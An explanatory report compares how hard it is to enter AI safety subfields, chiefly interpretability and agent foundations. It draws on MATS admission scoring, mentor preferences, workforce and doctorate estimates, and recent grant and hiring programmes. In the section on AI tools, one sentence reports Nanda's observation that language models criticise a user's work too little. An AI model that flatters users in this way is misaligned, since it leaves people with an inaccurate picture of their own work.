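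Logicians can try interpretability without much preparation. In 2025–26, the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) offered its logic students a four-week project on the subject. ILLC's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* lists some knowledge of Python as the prerequisite. Students spent the first week on lectures and papers, then worked in groups, applying existing tools to the same small model. A two-week bootcamp in Oxford in 2025, which was not specifically for logicians, asked for basic linear algebra and Python, and some familiarity with AI safety, according to OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*.

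### Requirements in five subfields

The MATS fellowship divides its research into streams, each with its own mentors and agenda. The table draws mainly on the stream and track descriptions that MATS published in 2026.

| Subfield | Knowledge | Tools | Computing cost | Time to learn that an idea is wrong | Need for a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Linear algebra, some probability and calculus, how transformers work | Python, PyTorch, software for reading and changing activations | Free to start, then a rented graphics processor | Often hours or days | Moderate; beginners can start alone |
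| Agent foundations | Proofs, logic, probability, philosophical judgment | Mostly pen and paper | Almost none | Days for a faulty proof, months or years for a poor definition | High |
| ELK and other theory | Advanced mathematics, such as complexity theory or statistical physics | Proofs, sometimes small experiments | Low to moderate | Quickly if someone finds a counterexample, otherwise months | High |
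| Evaluations | Programming, experimental design, often a specialism such as cybersecurity | Python, testing software such as Inspect | Fees for running models | Hours or days for a broken test, longer if it measures the wrong ability | Moderate |
| Governance | How government works, technical literacy, often security or foreign policy | Clear writing | Almost none | Weeks or months, from expert readers | Moderate to high |

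The last two columns are rough judgments based on the kind of work and the contact that mentors offer. MATS fellows in any subfield can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and the agent foundations stream adds a two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the group behind ELK, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual, and a typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

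Empirical researchers also rely on supervisors. At LASR Labs, a London programme, teams of three or four write a paper in 13 weeks under an experienced researcher. But an interpretability student whose supervisor is away can still learn from running the next experiment.

Computing costs matter most to people outside programmes like MATS, which is giving each winter 2027 fellow $24,000 for computing, double what it announced for summer 2026. An agent foundations fellow might spend almost none of it, and someone without a fellowship could do the same work at home.

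### An engineer and a logician apply to MATS

In summer 2026, MATS gave each applicant to its empirical track a score, which it used to help decide whose applications the mentors would see. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* sets out the rule:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Mathematics therefore made up 7% of the total (0.35 × 0.20). Relevance was 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matched the streams they chose, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant.

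The final score ran from 0 to 4. The table uses the same scale to score two invented applicants on every skill. One is an engineer with modest research skills but directly relevant experience, and the other is a logician who is an excellent researcher in a distant subject.

| Skill | Weight | Engineer's score | Engineer's points | Logician's score | Logician's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, after relevance | 0.500 | 2 × 1.0 | 1.000 | 4 × 0.60 | 1.200 |
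| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 4 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.175 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 4 | 0.420 | 2 | 0.210 |
| Mathematics | 0.070 | 2 | 0.140 | 4 | 0.280 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 3 | 0.450 | 3 | 0.450 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 2.710 | | 2.315 |

The average empirical applicant who reached the mentors scored 2.46, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. The engineer scored above that average and the logician below it. The logician's perfect mathematics score adds only 0.28 points, while the discount for distant experience subtracts 0.80. If MATS had counted the logician's research as adjacent, the logician would have scored 2.815, more than the engineer.

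MATS had chosen these weights by judgment, and mentors turned out to have somewhat different preferences. Using a sample of 480 applicants, MATS calculated which weights would best have predicted whether any stream's mentors ranked an applicant, meaning they listed the person as someone they wanted. This raised the weight on mathematics from 7% to 23% and lowered that on machine learning engineering from 17.5% to zero. The improvement in prediction was small. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, the new weights would score the ranked one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the original weights.

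Interpretability mentors valued mathematics most. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher roughly tripled the odds that an interpretability stream would rank an applicant, with other scores equal. Mentors in AI control streams cared more about software engineering and soft skills, and mathematics made little difference in streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. According to interpretability guides, newcomers need only a little mathematics, but knowing more seems to help applicants compete for a mentor.

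These estimates are uncertain, partly because the interpretability streams ranked only 41 people. Most people in the sample had passed a filter that rewarded engineering. Those who passed with weak engineering needed other strengths, so engineering may look less useful in this group than it is. A high mathematics score may also reflect general ability that the other scores missed.

Nanda's stream instead selects people through a research trial. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned to have about 32 candidates try research online for five weeks before Nanda chose a smaller group. Of his trainees who also went through MATS's regular process, 14 did not pass the central scoring stage, yet at least one stream, possibly his own, ranked eight of them. The trial and the score evidently measured different things. Five weeks is long enough for a trial in interpretability because beginners can finish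 several small experiments in that time.

Admission tests may also be poor measures of what a researcher needs. MATS (2026) analyzed several cohorts and found that scores on a coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of those admitted. All the information in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Only admitted applicants were rated, so these results do not show that someone who can't code would do well.

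### How MATS chose theorists

This rule did not apply to the theory track. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the formula for the empirical track only. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains that governance applicants had a different rubric, in which analytical communication replaced technical execution.

Theory mentors ranked applicants by their own criteria. In the agent foundations stream, Abram Demski considered quality of fit "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Multiplying the two favours balanced applicants, so someone with 2.5 for each gets 6.25, while someone with 4 for philosophy and 1 for mathematics gets only 4, although both have a total of 5. But Demski said an applicant with great depth in one and almost none in the other could still be "an OK fit". An applicant would probably struggle to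 produce or check proofs without much mathematics, and might need philosophy to see which assumptions and theorems are worth studying.

The empirical formula does not include philosophical skill. The invented logician would therefore have been a stronger candidate for Demski's stream, provided some of their research had involved choosing definitions as well as proving theorems.

The theory track's general requirements are "serious mathematical maturity", independence, and clear writing about abstract ideas. MATS gives less weight to an applicant's background than to evidence of hard formal work, ideally in writing that mentors can read. Streams within the track vary a lot. One, on building theories of deep learning from simplified models, seeks applicants who know statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. Another, on how intelligent agents model, merge with and threaten one another, has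 no required qualifications, but its mentor looks for clear and curious thinking.

For winter 2027, theory applicants skip the standard tests of coding and research taste that empirical applicants take. They answer questions from the streams they choose, and mentors review their answers. They no longer have to pass a coding test, but they need to have written something that shows what they can do. That may be harder for a student whose university teaches logic but has nobody who works on agent foundations.

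### Is agent foundations harder to enter?

Agent foundations is difficult partly because of how much mathematics it requires. It draws on a wider range of subjects than interpretability, and its researchers have to write proofs, which an engineer may never have done. Interpretability depends mainly on linear algebra, which most machine learning students already know. The difference in difficulty is much smaller for a mathematician or a philosopher trained in logic, who may already know most of MIRI's basics and would have to learn Python to do interpretability. Corrigibility and the stream with no required qualifications are further evidence that some of the work needs little technical preparation.

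The two subfields differ more in their courses. Interpretability has ARENA, short bootcamps and university projects. For agent foundations, logic and probability courses are common, but they don't usually teach how to turn a question about trust or agency into mathematics. In its advice on technical skills, MATS recommends engineering practice and bootcamps such as ARENA, and does not mention a course in logic or proof. The Moonshot guide lists topics for agent foundations, but newcomers have to connect the work of different researchers themselves.

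Agent foundations also has fewer set problems than interpretability. An interpretability student can check exercises against published solutions, then repeat a published experiment and compare the results. In agent foundations, a student can work through Garrabrant's exercises or rederive a known theorem, such as the one about FairBots. Rederiving a theorem teaches proof techniques but gives no practice in deciding that programs which read each other's source code are a useful model of cooperation.

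Feedback on that decision is also the slowest. An interpretability researcher who suspects that a network uses some piece of information can often test this within an hour by changing an activation. Nanda tells beginners to try another approach if they have learned nothing for two hours. A theorist can find a gap in a proof fairly quickly, but can spend years proving correct theorems from a bad definition. Experienced colleagues may notice the problem sooner, so people without a mentor are at a greater disadvantage.

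Fast feedback can also mislead. A beginner who didn't use random tags as a control would have taken Hewitt and Liang's large probe for a success. Nanda warns that the more exciting a result is, the more likely it is to be false. In Nanda's experience, learning to choose good research questions takes months even in interpretability. Beginners can postpone learning this by borrowing an idea from a paper or a mentor, and interpretability has many more recent papers to borrow from than agent foundations does.

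Agent foundations seems harder to enter for most people, though the mathematics is probably not the main reason for those with a degree in a formal subject. A course with worked examples of good and bad definitions would help them more than another logic textbook. The documents show what mentors and teachers ask for, but not how long equally able people take to make a first contribution in each subfield.

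### What AI tools change

Language models have already made interpretability easier to enter. By September 2025, Nanda considered them a key learning tool because they often did better than novices, though they struggled to beat experts. His MATS fellows had improved strikingly over about six months, and he attributed a good part of this to better AI coding tools. But he tells students not to let models do their exercises, and recommends rewriting by hand any key experiment that a model mostly wrote, in case it has bugs.

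Newcomers still have to demonstrate some skills without help from a language model. For summer 2026, MATS did not let applicants use language models for any part of an application unless a particular test or form allowed it.

Language models could help newcomers to agent foundations by explaining proofs, writing extra exercises and looking for mistakes in the answers, which would partly make up for the shortage of courses. Proof software can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, so a mentor doesn't have to read every line. But someone has to state the theorem formally first, and the theory track at MATS counts finding "the right formalization" as part of the research. Proof software therefore speeds up feedback on the mathematics more than on the choice of definitions. Language models can comment on definitions too, but Nanda finds that they criticise a user's work too little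 and suggests telling them that someone else wrote it.

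## How many people can enter each subfield, 2025 and 2026

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time researchers count as one), up from about 300 in his estimate for 2022. He reached the new figure by listing 70 organisations, putting each in one category, and guessing the size of its safety staff from its website, LinkedIn and recent research.

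### People already at work

McAleese's rows for the two subfields add up as follows.

| | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations active in 2025 | 10 | 3 |
| FTEs | 122 | 8 |
| Share of all 604 active FTEs | 20% | 1% |
| Where they work | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29), Transluce (15), David Bau's group (12), six smaller organisations (26) | Dovetail Research (5), CORAL (2), Orthogonal (1) |

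MIRI is not in the table because McAleese says it stopped technical research in 2024. He had estimated that 10 FTEs worked on that research, more than at the other three organisations combined. He now lists MIRI under advocacy, with five FTEs.

Interpretability therefore has about 15 times as many FTEs as agent foundations, or 7 times as many if we include MIRI's former ten. It had 24 times as many conference papers. Much of the gap in papers probably comes from the number of researchers rather than reviewers' attitudes. The comparison is rough because many people who write interpretability papers work in university groups that McAleese does not list.

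Putting each organisation in one category also distorts the totals. All of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although its safety researchers work on other subjects too. None of Google DeepMind's 30 do, although it has a mechanistic interpretability team. Timaeus, with eight FTEs, counts as interpretability but works largely on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. ARC has four FTEs in a category of its own, and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group has eight under multi-agent alignment. Counting both groups as agent foundations would raise that category's total from 8 FTEs to 20.

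The totals are probably too low as well. One reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years, and asked whether the current figure might be 50% to 100% too low for the same reason. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a simpler method, which assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. If the reader was right, interpretability has roughly 180 to 240 FTEs and agent foundations 12 to 16. Agent foundations may need a larger correction, because independent researchers are not listed on staff pages. ILIAD planned its 2026 agent foundations conference for about 35 people, over four times McAleese's figure for the whole subfield.

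### Applicants to MATS

Applications give some idea of how many people want to enter. MATS received 2,203 for summer 2026. Applicants could choose several tracks, and 1,683 chose empirical while 687 chose theory. MATS's own counts do not support the statement in its summary that theory applicants passed most stages at higher rates than empirical applicants.

| Stage | Empirical | Share of previous stage | Theory | Share of previous stage |
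|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | | 687 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,592 | 94.6% | 600 | 87.3% |
| Reached the mentors | 638 | 40.1% | 229 | 38.2% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 147 | 23.0% | 75 | 32.8% |
| Received an offer | 107 | 72.8% | 36 | 48.0% |

Theory applicants did better than empirical applicants only at the stage where mentors decided whom to rank. Overall, 5.2% of theory applicants received offers, compared with 6.4% of empirical applicants. The rates in the middle of the table are less certain than the overall rates. In MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 1,059 applicants reached the mentors' stage, but in the analysis used for the counts above, 804 did.

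People who chose theory were not necessarily offered places to do theory. MATS made 126 offers. Of the people who received them, 107 had chosen empirical research and 36 had chosen theory, so at least 17 had chosen both and may have received their offers from empirical streams. At most 19 had chosen theory without also choosing empirical research. Applicants also changed their minds, and some ended up in streams they had not marked at the start. Of the 108 who accepted, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 18 joined one that was not on their preference list, often because they had not submitted a list.

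An offer to do theory may not be for agent foundations. In autumn 2026, the theory track at MATS also included streams on the moral status of AI systems, how neural networks represent the world, and AI systems that prove their outputs are correct. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of alignment research, lists 65 papers under nine theoretical agendas, including 10 papers under agent foundations. A broader definition could add three neighbouring agendas, for a total of 30 papers: agents that modify themselves, the theory of how minds form concepts, and a learning-theoretic account of agency. If the 36 offers divided in the same proportions, 6 to 17 of them were for agent foundations. The true number may be lower, because some of the 36 were probably for empirical work.

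### New doctorates and conference authors

MATS attracts only people who have heard of it and want to move into AI safety, so a wider count has to start from the disciplines that train them. In 2024, US universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences, according to NCSES, the federal agency that collects statistics on science and engineering. Only 295 of these were in artificial intelligence as a separate field, but many machine learning students take a degree called computer science. In an earlier edition of the Computing Research Association (CRA) survey of North American departments, 28% of new computing doctorates were in AI or machine learning, as Inside Higher Ed reported. Applying that share to the 2,595 doctorates gives about 730, so the United States seems to produce between 300 and 730 new machine learning doctorates a year.

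The supply of doctoral graduates may shrink. In CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, doctorates rose by 14.4%, to 2,048, among departments that reported in both years, but those departments admitted 12.8% fewer new doctoral students, which will take several years to affect the number of graduates. CRA also reports that applications from abroad grew from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025 and domestic applications grew by 44%, so a lack of interest did not cause the fall in admissions.

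US universities awarded 2,247 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2022, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex*. This is the best official figure for logic, but it is an upper limit because mathematical logic is a small specialism within mathematics. If logic accounts for 1% to 3% of the total, US universities produce 22 to 67 new logicians a year. Formal philosophy, the parts of philosophy that use logic and probability, may produce about as many. Both figures are guesses, but even if they are several times too low, these disciplines are far smaller than machine learning.

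The number of new doctorates also understates how many people do machine learning. ICML 2026 received 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's announcement *ICML 2026*, while Kim and colleagues reported 24,661. Heidelberg's figure works out to about 33 submissions for every new US doctorate in machine learning, using the higher estimate of 730 doctorates. Most authors must therefore be current students, people from other countries, or researchers who finished their training years ago.

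### An estimate of each pool

These figures are enough to roughly estimate how many people could enter each subfield. Training here means six months of full-time study, which is more than Nanda's plan for interpretability requires.

For interpretability, the low estimate of people ready now is a tenth of ICML's 17,886 reviewers, the share assumed to work closely enough with trained networks already. The high estimate is a quarter of all 76,159 authors, also an assumed share.

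Agent foundations needs more steps because logicians and formal philosophers have no single large conference.

1. Logic and formal philosophy together produce 45 to 135 new US doctorates a year, on the guesses above.
2. Ten years of graduates makes 450 to 1,350 people.
3. If the whole world trains two to four times as many as the United States, there are 900 to 5,400 specialists.
4. Between 5% and 20% of them can already turn a question about agency into a useful definition and prove something about it.

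Some mathematicians from other specialisms could retrain for either subfield. US universities award about 2,000 doctorates a year, and universities worldwide award about four times as many, which gives about 80,000 of these mathematicians over ten years. The high estimates assume that after six months of retraining, a quarter of them could do interpretability and a tenth could do agent foundations.

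| Pool | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, ready now | 10% of ICML reviewers: 1,800 | 25% of ICML authors: 19,000 |
| Agent foundations, ready now | 5% of 900 specialists: 45 | 20% of 5,400 specialists: 1,100 |
| Interpretability, after six months | 30% of ICML authors: 23,000 | All ICML authors and 20,000 mathematicians: 96,000 |
| Agent foundations, after six months | Half of 900 specialists: 450 | All 5,400 specialists and 8,000 mathematicians: 13,000 |

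The interpretability pool is larger in every row. For people who are ready now, it is 17 to 40 times as large, comparing low estimates with low and high with high. The percentages are the weakest part of the calculation. If half of all logicians and formal philosophers were ready now, the agent foundations pool would be 450 to 2,700 people, and the two ranges would overlap. The 2016 reviewer of MIRI's paper on proof-checking software estimated that about 20 people in the world could immediately start one particular follow-up project, and would therefore probably choose a share lower than half.

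Training narrows the gap only if ordinary mathematicians can learn to do agent foundations. Without the 8,000 retrained mathematicians, the high estimate for agent foundations after six months falls from 13,000 to 5,400. These mathematicians already know how to write proofs, but six months may not be long enough for them to learn to choose definitions.

The table also leaves out people who have neither a doctorate nor a conference paper. Of the applicants to MATS for summer 2026, 35% had a bachelor's degree and 32% a master's, according to its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Many of them could probably start in interpretability. The omission matters less for agent foundations, though talented students have entered it.

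The lowest estimate for agent foundations, 45 people, is over five times the number of FTEs that McAleese found there. But if only one in ten of those 45 wanted to do the work, there would be four or five candidates, and skill would limit the subfield. One in ten of the highest estimate would be 110 candidates. For interpretability, one in ten of the lowest estimate is 180 people, more than all the FTEs in McAleese's table. A shortage of skilled people is therefore possible in agent foundations but unlikely in interpretability.

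### What happened when a funder invited other disciplines

The Alignment Project, a large grant programme, has tested whether theorists can be found. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Applications closed on 10 September, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications.

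The funded projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with which rules lead self-interested people to a good result. They plan to apply it to AI systems, which differ from people in that a designer can decide what they remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that draws on physics. They want to predict statistically which of the many possible solutions a network will reach. Two other economists, Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, won a grant for a project on misalignment and trust between people and AI (Toulouse School of Economics, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026). Canada's share of the programme went to four projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and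 physics, each with $165,000 for its first year (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026).

This is good evidence against the claim that alignment theory cannot attract trained people. Bergemann and Morris had long careers in economics and already knew mechanism design. But it is much weaker evidence about agent foundations. The 800 applications were not all theoretical, and one of the largest-scale ideas among the winners, Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", involves building and training a system. Academics also apply for grants because they need money, and some of the rejected teams may have had little to offer alignment.

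Money may have limited the number of winners more than quality did. UK AISI awarded £27 million to 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, an average of £450,000 each. At that average, the £15 million available at the launch would have paid for about 33 projects. New partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, supplied the rest of the £27 million before UK AISI announced the winners.

### Problems in a discipline's own terms

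UK AISI addressed its call to outsiders. *Our priority research areas* posed the problems as questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so applicants could go straight to their own field. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates".

Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, defended this approach in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving said scientists are motivated by well-posed problems, and many experts who have heard of alignment may not know which of its problems suit their tools. He wanted researchers to write problems in each discipline's language and to say what each formal version captures and misses. He also estimated that alignment research so far totals a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful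 of approaches. A single new idea could therefore matter more than many extra people. For example, a few ideas about functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse made modern cryptography possible.

The 2016 reviewers struggled to see why MIRI wanted its theorems, which fits Irving's account. Restating a question about a network's behaviour as a conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, can remove this difficulty. Researchers working on heuristic arguments try to explain formally what a network's calculations do, and they have already produced such conjectures. A complexity theorist can try to prove or refute one without first forming a view on the risks of AI.

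However, the Alignment Project offered clear problems and large grants at the same time, so its results cannot separate their effects. Publishing the same questions without funding would be one way to find out how much the wording matters. Some problems in agent foundations may also be hard to state clearly, because researchers are still looking for the right definitions of concepts such as agency. Giving logicians a finished definition makes the problem readable to them but leaves out the hardest part of the work, which is finding the definition.

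### Mentors, jobs and pay

Figures from MATS point to a shortage of mentors. Of the theory applicants whom at least one stream ranked, 39 received no offer. The empirical track had 40 such applicants, although more than twice as many people applied to it. Mentors may have ranked some of these people only as reserves, and many probably appear in both groups because they chose both tracks. Still, the theory mentors seem to have found more people they would accept than they had places for.

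More mentors would increase those places. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so each additional mentor makes room for only one or two more fellows. Attracting more applicants would do less. Applications rose from 878 to 2,210 over three cohorts, with no sign that MATS had been short of applicants. In the four cohorts before summer 2026, mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, regardless of the number of applicants.

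Trained theorists also need jobs. MATS reports that three-quarters of its fellows from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. If the same share of the 6 to 17 possible agent foundations fellows sought such work, roughly 5 to 13 people would be looking for jobs after one summer, in a subfield where McAleese found eight people. Graduates of an interpretability stream could apply to Anthropic, Goodfire or a university group, while those from an agent foundations stream would more likely need a personal grant or move to another subfield.

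Resolution, the largest new employer of theorists, does not plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring. Irving and other researchers from UK AISI founded the nonprofit in 2026 with most of the leadership of Timaeus, and it aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. Agent foundations is one of its several interests, along with learning theory, debate between AI systems, and heuristic arguments. Its founders consider the shortage of experienced researchers a bottleneck for the whole field, and admit that they may make it worse by recruiting the same people as everyone else. Senior theorists who join Resolution may also have less time to supervise students elsewhere.

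Low pay now explains less of the shortage than it did. For summer 2027, MATS is offering a stipend of $19,200 for under 12 weeks, plus free housing and food. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises salaries well above those at nonprofits and universities, but not the equity that leading AI developers can offer. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) decided on the grant within six weeks but made $52 million of it depend partly on whether Resolution manages to hire, evidently because it thought suitable people might be harder to find than funding.

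Academics who want to stay at their universities face a different problem, because their funding may not last. UK AISI first said that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. More than 700 teams had applied without success. A professor may hesitate to take on a doctoral student in a new subject without knowing who will fund the later years.

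Better AI could reduce the number of people needed for theory. Resolution's founders want to automate much of their research, encouraged by results such as an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. They suspect that choosing good definitions is the hardest part of mathematics, and think that models are worse at it than the best human researchers. If they are right, automation will reduce the need for people who can prove theorems more than for people who can choose good definitions.
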